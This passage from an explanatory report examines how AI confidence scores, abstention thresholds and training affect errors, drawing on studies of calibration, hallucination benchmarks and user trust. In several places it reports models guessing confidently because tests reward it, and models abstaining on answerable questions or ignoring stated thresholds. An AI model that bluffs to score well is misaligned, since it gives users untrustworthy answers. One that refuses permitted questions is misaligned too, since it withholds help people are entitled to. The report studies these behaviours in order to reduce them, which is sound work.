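Training a model to assess itself can also make it worse at answering. Across six models, versions trained to output only a verdict kept on average about a third of their original performance in maths and a fifth in science. Training with rewards avoided this loss. Using a separate judge avoids it too, because this doesn't change the model. But in another of the team's comparisons, using Qwen3-4B, such a judge scored 0.71, while the model trained with rewards scored 0.85.

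### Why better calibration may not help

A developer can fix a score's calibration without improving its ranking at all.

Suppose a model gives a score of 0.99 to 100 answers, 0.95 to another 100 and 0.90 to another 100, but is right on only 90, 70 and 50 of them. A developer who discovers this on questions with known answers can replace 0.99 with 0.90, 0.95 with 0.70 and 0.90 with 0.50. The scores are now calibrated, but the answers are in the same order, so the risk-coverage curve is unchanged. Selective risk is still 10% if the system gives the top 100 answers, 20% if it gives the top 200 and 30% if it gives them all.

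The new scores do make it easier to choose a point on that curve. If an error loses three points, Chow's rule sets the threshold at 0.75. With the original scores, the system would then give all 300 answers and earn 210 − 3 × 90 = −60 points. With the corrected scores, it would give only the top 100 and earn 90 − 3 × 10 = 60 points. The developer could have got the same result from the original scores with a threshold of 0.97, and either setting may be unsuitable for a different set of questions.

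The most widely used correction, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by the same number, *T*, before applying softmax. With only two labels, this never changes which of two answers ranks higher, but with three or more it occasionally does. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, one input has raw scores of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. When *T* is 1, the first input has higher confidence than the second, 0.58 against 0.51. When *T* is 3, it has lower confidence, 0.41 against 0.43. Such reversals require an unusual combination of raw scores, so temperature scaling seldom improves the ranking by much.

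Some corrections to confidence scores make the ranking of answers worse. Histogram binning divides the scores into a few ranges and gives every answer in a range the same score. The new scores may match the answers' accuracy more closely, but a threshold can no longer separate the better answers in a range from the worse ones.

Yang and colleagues give an example of good calibration with poor discrimination. They trained one version of Qwen3-4B on explanations written by a stronger model. It predicted that it could solve 82.4% of the maths questions, and it solved 81.8%. Yet its predictions about individual questions were right only 79.0% of the time. Predicting success on every question would have been right 81.8% of the time, but would have given the model no way to decide when to abstain.

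### The gap to an ideal selector

An ideal selector would let through every right answer before any wrong one. If a model is right on 80% of questions, the ideal accuracy is 100% at any coverage up to 80%. Beyond that, only wrong answers remain, so accuracy at coverage *c* falls to 0.8/*c*, which is 89% when the system answers 90% of questions and 80% when it answers them all.

Rabanser and Papernot measure how far a real system falls short of this ideal at each level of coverage. If the system in the example is right on 92% of its answers at 80% coverage, the gap there is 8 percentage points. They prove that, with high probability, the gap measured on a test is no larger than the sum of four parts, and add a fifth for problems that arise in practice:

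gap ≤ noise + model limits + ranking error + sampling error + training and shift

Noise is uncertainty that no model could remove, as when a picture is so blurred that people disagree about what it shows. Rabanser and Papernot found that, in sets of images labelled by several people, accuracy at a given coverage was lower on the images with more disagreement. They also tested Gemma 3 4B, a small open language model, on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the questions by how much people and language models agreed on them. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the gap was 0.107 on the full set, 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. The noisiest quarter may contain harder questions as well as more ambiguous ones, because both can reduce agreement.

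Model limits are errors that a more capable model would avoid. Larger image classifiers came closer to their ideal curves than a simple one did. Among language models, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 had an accuracy of 59.6% on MMLU, and the 12-billion version had 74.5%. The larger version also came closer to the best possible selection for its own accuracy, with an average gap of 0.082 compared with 0.107 for the smaller one.

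Ranking error is the accuracy lost because the score lets through the wrong answers. Here the experiments matched the theory. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling clearly improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, since the networks can disagree on an image that each would label confidently. The same pattern held for the small Gemma model.

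Sampling error comes from testing on a limited number of questions. Rabanser and Papernot derived its size mathematically and did not vary it in their main experiments. It shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

The remaining part covers imperfect training and changes in the inputs. The researchers tested image classifiers on pictures with added blur, noise, fog and other damage, and on tissue samples from a different hospital. As the damage worsened, the gap widened, and abstaining did less to separate easy images from hard ones. This is a particular problem for a confidence threshold, because a drop in accuracy would matter less if confidence fell with it.

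The five parts of the gap overlap. A larger model often both ranks its answers better and makes fewer errors, and the sum of the parts is only an upper limit. The analysis also treats every error as equally bad, so it doesn't show whether the errors that get through are harmful. Developers can still use it to choose what to fix, because more labelled questions won't correct a poor ranking and rescaling the scores won't make an ambiguous question clear.

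### Fewer errors, all of them confident

Even the perfectly calibrated system in the 1,000-question example makes confident errors. Its top group contains 600 answers with a score of 0.98, and 12 of them are wrong. When the system answers everything, those 12 are about a tenth of its 116 errors. They are 12 of the 68 errors at a threshold of 0.5, 12 of 32 at 0.75, and all 12 at 0.95.

Raising the threshold therefore makes errors rarer, but those that remain all have high confidence scores. An office that uses the strictest setting would see 12 errors instead of 116, each with a score of 0.98. This happens because the threshold removes the errors with lower scores, not because the system has become overconfident. A score of 0.98 means that two in every hundred such answers should be wrong.

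This follows from how thresholds work and does not by itself show that the remaining errors are absurd. All 12 remaining errors could be slightly wrong dates for obscure battles, and the 104 that the threshold blocked could include plenty of nonsense. Whether confident errors tend to look absurd depends on what causes them.

### Unknown unknowns

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) calls errors that a model makes with low confidence "known unknowns" and those it makes with high confidence "unknown unknowns". The distinction comes from *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2015).

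Their main example is a program that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two groups, so the program may learn to rely on it and ignore noses and whiskers. When it later sees a white dog, it confidently labels the dog a cat. Any person would notice the mistake at once, because people don't identify dogs by colour. Such a blind spot can produce a confident, absurd error, and the confidence score gives no warning because the program treats the white dog as it would a white cat.

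Attenberg and his co-authors used people to find confident errors. According to Lakkaraju and colleagues, these people searched without any help from an algorithm. The errors they found tended to follow patterns. For example, a program that mislabels one white dog will probably mislabel others.

Lakkaraju's team used this clustering to reduce the human work to checking labels. Their method needs only the program's answers and confidence scores, along with a description of each input:

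1. Choose a label that would be costly to get wrong, such as "cat", and collect the inputs to which the program gave that label with a confidence above a set level. The experiments used 0.65, which is low for a confident error.
2. Group inputs that have similar features and similar confidence scores.
3. Ask a person for the true label of one input from each group.
4. Keep asking, mostly about groups that have already produced errors, but also about groups that the person has hardly checked. Stop when the budget for checking runs out.

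The team tested the method on 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, with only black dogs and cats of other colours in the training half. The search returned often to groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and spent little time on white cats, which the program had learned to recognise. The dataset's existing labels stood in for the person, so the experiment did not test how well people would do the checking. If the errors were scattered at random rather than clustered, the method would do no better than checking inputs at random.

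Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest that developers who find a blind spot retrain the program on the examples they found, or have it abstain whenever a new input falls into a group where the search found errors. The abstention rule could block the label "cat" on a white dog even when the program's confidence is 0.99. A confidence threshold high enough to block that label would also block most of the real cats.

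Unfamiliar inputs cause a related problem. Ruggieri and Pugnana distinguish abstaining on ambiguous inputs, which lie near the boundary between two labels, from abstaining on novel ones, which lie far from anything in the training data. The softmax response works better for ambiguous inputs. If the toaster lies far from every cat and dog in the training data and also far from the boundary between them, it gets a high score. A separate check for novelty can help. They cite a medical system that makes no prediction for patients younger than those in its training data.

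A novelty check won't find every blind spot, though. Lakkaraju's team compared their search with two methods that picked the photographs least like the training data. Both did worse, even though only they had access to that data. A white dog may not differ much from the training photographs if those include many white cats.

### Easy questions that models still get wrong

People often find such errors in current language models during ordinary use and post them online. Kelly and colleagues began *Humanity's First Exam* by collecting widely shared posts about elementary mistakes, then wrote new questions to test the same skills. They kept a question only if it was simple to explain, people could answer it without special knowledge, and a leading model's failure would appear "logically absurd". At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries.

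Because of that last condition, the results are more useful for showing which kinds of easy question models get wrong than for estimating how often models fail in everyday use. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. In one question, models see a neon sign and have to name the colour of the third letter of each word. More time to reason helped far less with such questions than with text and symbols.

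Two other tests found problems with models' vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested models on 2,876 questions, with tasks ranging from reading text in pictures to following moving objects, and found consistent weaknesses on things that people do easily. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used 85 visual puzzles, many of which involve counting shapes or tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%. Newer models have since replaced those six, and the puzzles are much further from everyday use than a question about coffee mugs.

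An error rate doesn't measure confidence, so these results don't show how many of the failures would pass a strict threshold. They do give some indication of how many would recur under repeated sampling. Kelly's team arranged the questions in 136 families of four closely related versions and put each version to the models four times. The best five models were right roughly 97% of the time. If their errors fell at random, they would get all 16 answers right in only about 61% of families. The actual average was 85.8% because the errors were concentrated in particular families, about 19 of the 136 for a typical top model. The errors were not completely consistent, since these models got at least one answer right in every family. Asking the same question again would expose some of these errors and repeat others.

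## Why language models guess, and whether they follow a stated threshold

Unless a developer adds a confidence threshold to a finished model, whether the user gets an answer or "I don't know" depends mainly on the model's training. In their 2026 *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues, three of whom have worked for OpenAI, argue that training so often produces a guess because learning to predict text makes some errors unavoidable at first, and the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing.

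### Facts that appear only once

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, a stage called **pretraining**. Kalai's team proved that this stage would produce errors even if the text contained no mistakes.

Their proof compares writing a true statement with the easier task of recognising one. Suppose a model has to sort statements into valid and invalid, where half come from the same source as the training text and half are errors picked at random. It can do this by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above a set cutoff. The error rate when the model writes is then at least

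2 × (error rate when sorting) − *V*/*E* − *δ*,

where *V* is the number of valid statements, *E* is the number of possible errors, and *δ* measures how far the model departs from its training text. If nothing in the text helps the model tell true statements from false ones, it will also write false ones.

Birthdays are the standard example, because no pattern links a person's name to a date. A birthday that the training text mentions exactly once is a **singleton**. If 20% of the birthday facts in the text are singletons, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

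The bound depends on facts the model has seen only once because they help estimate how much it has not seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a collector catches 100 insects, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net. The chance that the next insect belongs to a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, if many birthdays appear only once in a text, this suggests that many others are missing from it. A model asked for one of the missing birthdays has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing right.

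The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

where *s* is the share of singletons, *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays) and *N* is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples and *s* at 20%, the two middle terms take off about 2 percentage points, which leaves a minimum error rate of 18% if *δ* is zero. With one million examples they take off about 12 points, and the minimum is only 8%.

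Pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero because it rewards the model for matching its training text. But a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. The bound does not rule this out, because the model's replies look nothing like the training text and *δ* is therefore large. Later training can therefore bring errors below the bound. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that such errors are inevitable, because models can abstain.

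The bound covers arbitrary facts, but models make other kinds of error too. They often invent books and articles, although real titles tend to appear many times in the training text. Kalai and his co-authors suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They say models miscount letters because models process text in chunks that are usually longer than a letter. The bound doesn't explain the car wash advice either, because missing knowledge doesn't fully account for it.

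### Why guessing wins on tests

After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly to reduce these errors. They then compare versions on tests that usually mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

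Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench's grading instructions suggest 3 or 4 points out of 10 for a reply that does not help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains invented facts.

Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it made more than three times as many errors. When the prompt said that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini stopped declining and scored 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. This shows that GPT-5-mini scored lower on the ordinary test because it abstained, since it knew at least as much as o4-mini.

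### Stating the scoring rule in the question

A test can discourage guessing by taking off points for errors, but a model can't adjust to the penalty unless it is told what the penalty is. The *Nature* paper therefore proposes **open rubrics**, which state in the question how right answers, wrong answers and abstentions are scored. For example, a question might state that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns nothing. The model should then answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

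This is Chow's rule with the points rescaled. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −3 for an error, which are the scores under a penalty of *L* = 3.

The researchers tried open rubrics on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answered each question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. When the rubric set no penalty, abstaining made no sense, so the model picked the better of its two answers.

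These are GPT-5's average scores per question:

| Scoring | GPT-5 alone | With the consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| Rule not stated, no penalty | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Rule not stated, *L* = 1 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Rule stated, no penalty | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Rule stated, *L* = 1 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The top two rows score the same replies in two ways, so we can also calculate from them how many errors GPT-5 made. Without the check, it got 49% right and about 44% wrong. With the check, it got 42% right and about 14% wrong. The check removed roughly 30 wrong answers per 100 questions but also 7 right ones, so it lowered the model's accuracy, the figure that developers most often advertise. With the rule stated, the check improved the score in both cases. The other three models showed the same pattern.

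Stating the rule also helped GPT-5 without the check, raising its score at *L* = 1 from 0.05 to 0.18. In all cases but one, the four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a model that always abstained would have beaten them. A negative score at *L* = 3 means fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, even though it was instructed to answer only when more than 75% confident.

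Kalai and his co-authors acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold in real conversations. A test with no stated rule is closer to everyday use in that respect, and could also measure whether a model treats an error about a lift's weight limit as more serious than one about an acronym without being told to. Their scoring also has no category for hedged answers such as "I would guess 1842". Open rubrics, which state the threshold, can show whether a model can adjust to the stakes, but a good score would not guarantee that it does so when a bookkeeper asks for a tax deadline without stating one.

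### Abstaining more without following the threshold

If a model abstains more often when a prompt states a threshold, it may be applying the threshold, or it may just be reacting to the mention of abstaining. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, designed a set of tests to tell these apart. A model that follows a stated threshold to good effect must meet three requirements:

1. It treats abstaining as an available reply.
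2. It compares the threshold with a probability of being right.
3. It has a usable estimate of that probability and acts on it.

Moon tested 12 checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from different stages of training. They came from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The prompts used Kalai's wording for the rule, with thresholds including 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Some prompts added an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain".

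The table gives the average share of 500 factual questions on which the checkpoints abstained:

| Prompt | No rule | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised the checkpoints' abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the stricter threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule requires more abstention as the threshold rises.

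Abstention had little room to rise from 93% with the line, but it also failed to rise without the line, where it had plenty of room. Moon also tested other, mostly larger open models, including four that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line. The stricter threshold raised abstention in those four by at most 3.4 percentage points.

Individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model that follows the rule should never abstain at a lower threshold and answer the same question at a higher one. Without the "I abstain" line, the checkpoints did this on 13.5% of questions on average, and one did so on 40%. Moon notes that some reversals could be noise, or could occur because the stated threshold changed the model's estimate of its chance of being correct.

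Moon tested whether the checkpoints could apply a threshold when given the probability that their answer was right. Each prompt contained the checkpoint's own answer, that probability and the rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. For example, if the answer is 80% likely to be right, the checkpoint should give it at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. On a scale where 0 means the threshold made no difference and 1 means perfect compliance, the checkpoints averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own chances of being right on ordinary questions with the "I abstain" line, the higher threshold changed their abstention rate by only about 3 points.

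It is less clear whether the checkpoints used their own confidence estimates when abstaining. Moon compared their abstentions with those of a filter that withheld the same number of answers, choosing the ones with the lowest P(True), the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. On average, the checkpoints withheld about 7 more correct answers per 100 abstentions than the filter did. But the result varied widely between checkpoints and changed with the grading method.

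### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model doesn't apply a stated threshold, a developer can apply it instead. Moon told each checkpoint never to abstain, corrected its P(True) scores using questions with known answers, and released an answer only if the corrected score was above the threshold. This filter released answers to 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. With the "I abstain" line, the checkpoints answered 7% to 9% of questions at every threshold.

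At a threshold of 0.5, where an error loses one point, the filter earned about 18 points per 100 questions, compared with 5 for the checkpoints' own decisions, and it scored higher for all 12 checkpoints. The filter's answers were right 71% of the time, compared with 82% for the checkpoints' own, but it gave several times as many. Most of its advantage seems to come from answering more questions rather than choosing them better. At 0.75, the difference was too small to be sure of. At 0.9, the filter did slightly better, but it earned hardly more than a system that never answers.

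Those results relied on known answers from the same set of questions. When Moon corrected the scores on TriviaQA and used them on PopQA, another set of factual questions, the filter answered 29% of questions at a threshold of 0.75 and got so many wrong that it scored below a system that always abstains. It also scored about 28 points per 100 questions lower than the checkpoints' own decisions with the "I abstain" line. With scores corrected on PopQA and used on TriviaQA, the filter was too cautious but still beat the checkpoints at 0.5.

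Moon tested no frontier models, the most capable systems available, and used only short factual questions. The four leading models in the *Nature* study did respond to the stated threshold, so the almost flat response in small models may not hold for frontier models. Size made some difference even among the open models: at a threshold of 0.75, OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters scored well above the score for always abstaining, while all 12 smaller checkpoints scored below it.

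However, some evidence points to the same problem in a larger model. Moon cites a 2026 study by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. If the bookkeeper tells her assistant to answer only when it is 90% sure, it may well abstain more often, but that would not show that its remaining answers are 90% likely to be right.

### Training a model to abstain

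Another approach is to train the model to abstain when it would otherwise be wrong. This can reduce errors in two ways, because training may improve the answers themselves or improve the choice of which to withhold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separate the two with a simple count:

errors left = errors before − net corrections − wrong answers withheld

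Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it corrects 8 of those errors but makes 3 new ones, a net gain of 5. It also abstains on 30 questions, 24 of which it got wrong before. That leaves 40 − 5 − 24 = 11 errors among 70 answers, a selective risk of about 16%. To compare two methods fairly, Zhang's team makes both answer the same share of questions.

They applied this to TruthRL, which uses **reinforcement learning**. The model tries many replies, and training makes high-reward replies more likely. TruthRL gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Across three open models and three sets of questions, it improved the answers every time, with an average net gain of about 5 corrected answers per 100 questions answered.

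TruthRL's abstentions were well targeted, but no better than those of a strong filter on the original model. About 84% of them were on questions that the original model had got wrong. A filter based on semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, reached 85%, while one based on the average probability of the words reached 59%. Abstention training therefore seems to teach a model when to abstain if the comparison is with a weak filter, but its advantage over a strong filter comes from better answers.

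This suggests training for accuracy alone and leaving abstention to a separate filter. Zhang and colleagues tried this, scoring abstentions the same as errors in training, which creates the incentive to guess that Kalai's team criticises. A small classifier then used the model's internal activity to select which answers to release. At matched coverage, this combination's selective risk averaged 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and it won 17 of 27 comparisons. The whole advantage came from Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before it answers. The combination did very slightly worse on the other two models. Rewarding guesses in training may therefore do little harm if a separate filter controls which answers the user sees.

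A separate filter also lets the developer change the threshold later. Retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining changed its coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. All of these models were small (7 or 8 billion parameters).

Terven and colleagues had less success with reinforcement learning. They trained four versions of Qwen3-14B that differed in how training compared replies and in whether the penalty matched the threshold in the prompt. On TriviaQA, the four versions earned between −0.027 and 0.009 points per question, close to the zero a model would earn by always abstaining. The differences between them were inconclusive. The team did not separate training's effect on the answers themselves from its effect on which answers the model chose to give.

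Part of the difficulty may come from the training method, which samples a group of replies to a question and compares each reward with the average of the others. In Terven's scoring, raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 takes 0.2 points off every answer, right or wrong, and leaves abstentions at zero. If every reply in a group is an answer, they all lose the same amount and the comparison doesn't change. The higher threshold therefore affects training only when a group contains both answers and abstentions.

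The same team's trained selector, which beat the original confidence filter on TriviaQA, scored 0.042 points per question. Both methods worked from the same list of answers, so the selector could only improve the choice of which ones to give. Most of the extra coverage came at the stricter threshold of 0.85, where the original filter released two answers out of 2,000 and the selector released about 21%.

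Moon tried to teach OLMo 3 to follow thresholds by training it on examples of when to answer at 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds did answer less as the threshold rose. But adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" made both versions answer about 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.75, up from 1% and 5%.

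### Abstaining and saying what is missing

A plain "I don't know" leaves the user to work out what to do next. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to explain what was missing when a question had no answer. For example, one problem is to find the value of *x*² + *y*, but *y* is never defined. The model can help the user by replying that it needs the value of *y*.

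The model earned 0.3 points for abstaining on an unanswerable question, and another 0.7 if its explanation matched a reference. It lost a point for abstaining on a question it could have answered from the information given.

After training, the model abstained on 68% of the unanswerable questions in the team's own test, up from 9%. It both abstained and correctly explained the problem on 55%, up from less than 1%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 49% to 57%, while wrongful abstentions on those questions rose from 19% to 20%. On a second test that the training had not drawn on, abstention again improved but accuracy hardly changed.

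Learning to abstain limited the model's gain in accuracy. Another version, trained without any unanswerable questions, got 67.5% of answerable questions right, about 10 points more than the full model, but it abstained on only 4% of the unanswerable ones.

The penalty for needless abstention also mattered. Without it, the model abstained on 82% of unanswerable questions but also on 36% of answerable ones. Liang and colleagues used language models to write the reference explanations and judge the replies, so the scores may not reflect some explanations that a person would find useful.

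### How often leading models guess

Small open models make these experiments affordable, but most people use much larger ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests current models on factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, reports what it calls the hallucination rate:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

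The hallucination rate here is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model got wrong or declined, whereas selective risk is the share of wrong answers among the questions it answered. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, gets 200 wrong and declines 200, its hallucination rate is 50% and its selective risk is 25%.

In autumn 2026, the rates that the firm published for leading models ranged from 4% to 59%:

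| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |

The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), and the one for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's higher rate of 59% doesn't necessarily mean that it guesses more, because the firm removed the easiest questions from the test in October.

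A model with a low hallucination rate does not necessarily answer more questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.1, at maximum effort, had the highest accuracy on the test, 68%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46. This implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong and guessed on roughly two-thirds of those it couldn't answer correctly, the highest rate in the table. Gemini 4 Carbon had a higher net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

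Which of these two models is better depends on the penalty for an error. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 scores 68 points per 100 questions and Carbon scores 59. If each error loses three points, Carbon scores about 45 and Fable 5.1 only about 2. These totals come from replies to prompts that stated no penalty, and either model might abstain more if the prompt stated one.

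## How people react to rare absurd errors and to frequent mild ones

The penalty *L* counts the damage an error does when somebody acts on it. An error can also do harm when somebody notices it, because it changes what that person expects from later answers. If the car wash reply leads the bookkeeper to stop using the assistant for spreadsheet formulas, which it gets right, she loses useful help even though she never followed the reply.

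### One error as evidence about the whole system

How much trust an error should cost depends on how much more often poor systems make it than good ones do. Suppose a good assistant makes mild errors, such as a date that is slightly off, in 2% of its answers and absurd ones in 0.01%. A poor assistant makes mild errors in 10% of its answers and absurd ones in 1%. Before the bookkeeper has seen any errors, she thinks there is a 5% chance that her assistant is a poor one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the chance after one error:

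0.05 × (rate in poor assistants) ÷ [0.05 × (rate in poor assistants) + 0.95 × (rate in good assistants)]

For a mild error this is 0.005 ÷ 0.024, or 21%. For an absurd error it is 0.0005 ÷ 0.000595, or 84%.

An error is evidence that an assistant is poor only to the extent that poor assistants make it more often than good ones. Poor assistants make mild errors five times as often as good ones, and absurd errors a hundred times as often. If both kinds made absurd errors equally often, the chance that the assistant is poor would stay at 5% after an absurd answer, however ridiculous it was. A large loss of trust therefore makes sense only if absurd errors are a sign of general incompetence. They usually are in people, since an accountant who can't subtract is unlikely to be good at tax. The link is weaker in language models, because models that do well on hard questions still fail some easy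 ones.

In this example, even a poor assistant gets 89% of its answers right. After an absurd error, the chance that the next answer is wrong rises from 2.5% to 9.6%. After a mild error, it rises to 3.9%. An absurd error therefore justifies checking more answers, but it is a weak reason to abandon an assistant whose next answer still has about a 90% chance of being right.

Trust should also return slowly after an error. A good assistant is right 98% of the time and a poor one 89%, so one right answer hardly distinguishes them. Bringing the chance that the assistant is a poor one back down to 5% would take 17 right answers in a row after a mild error and 48 after an absurd one.

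### Experiments in which easy or absurd errors cost more

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) ran two experiments in which people searched for targets with the help of an automated aid. In the first, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. In the second, it made errors either on difficult trials alone or on both kinds, and the errors were either misses or false alarms. In both experiments, people whose aid failed on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help. They also performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

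This effect may occur partly because people are more likely to notice when an aid misses an easy target than when it misses a difficult one, and errors reduce trust only if people notice them.

The bookkeeper doesn't know how often good and poor assistants make absurd errors, so she needs some substitute for those figures. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people rely on **human projection**, meaning they judge AI by what they know about other people. Someone who does this assumes that whatever is hard for a person is also hard for an AI system, and so takes failure on an easy task as strong evidence of low ability and success on a hard task as strong evidence of high ability.

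One study gave people and ChatGPT 3.5, now an old model, 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test. It measured a problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT got 82% of the problems right and the average person 67%, but whether ChatGPT got a problem right was unrelated to how difficult it was for people.

Other participants then earned money for accurate predictions. Of these, 222 predicted how a randomly chosen person had done, and 911 predicted how ChatGPT had done. Both groups expected worse results on problems that people find hard, though the slope was about half as steep for ChatGPT (0.32 against 0.65). Each participant made a prediction for one problem, learned the result on a different problem and then revised the prediction. Participants lowered their predictions for ChatGPT more after it failed a problem that was easy for people,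 and raised them more after it solved one that was hard. Since difficulty for people did not predict ChatGPT's results, these revisions made the predictions less accurate.

Projection can lead people to overuse an AI system as well as underuse it. In a smaller experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 participants each made 60 decisions about whether to give a maths problem to a person or to an AI system, and saw the result each time. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI system solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to a person and the hard ones to the AI system. When the system had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem, and 55% split the work correctly. When the researchers presented it as a plain "black box", 15% gave it every problem and 73% split the work correctly.

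Their field experiment comes closest to the car wash case. It used Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions by picking the nearest match from a set of prepared answers, sometimes wrongly. When a parent asked which brand of car seat to buy, one wrong answer explained where in the car to install a seat, and another discussed brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

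Dreyfuss and Raux searched about 2,200 real conversations for pairs like this. Parents rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question in the same way. The researchers kept five pairs in which the answers were equally useless but one was clearly more reasonable. They then showed 905 parents and expecting parents three good answers followed by two bad ones. The bad answers were the more reasonable ones for 451 participants and the less reasonable ones for the other 454.

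| After the two bad answers | More reasonable | Less reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in expected accuracy | Baseline | 80% larger |
| Drop in trust | Baseline | 75% larger |
| Chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles | 49% | 39% |
| Used the chatbot within three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

This is good evidence that absurdity itself matters, because both groups saw the same number of equally useless errors. The figures for later use are less reliable, since they correspond to about 15 people in one group and 6 in the other. The bad answers also came last, just before participants chose a link, which may have made their effect unusually strong.

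It is harder to establish whether the parents overreacted. Dewey answered most questions well, so anyone who concluded that it was useless was mistaken. But Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that projecting from human performance could be entirely rational for a user who knows little about a system.

### An experiment that found no clear difference

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected the same effect on what people would pay to use a tool. They registered their predictions in advance and recruited 577 American adults. Each participant watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed once, three times or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

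Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone whose bid was at least that high paid the price and used the tool. The best strategy under this procedure is to bid exactly what the chance is worth, so someone who expects the tool to succeed 60% of the time should bid $0.30.

| Errors in ten diagrams | Average bid |
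|---|---|
| One | $0.27 |
| Three | $0.24 |
| Five | $0.21 |

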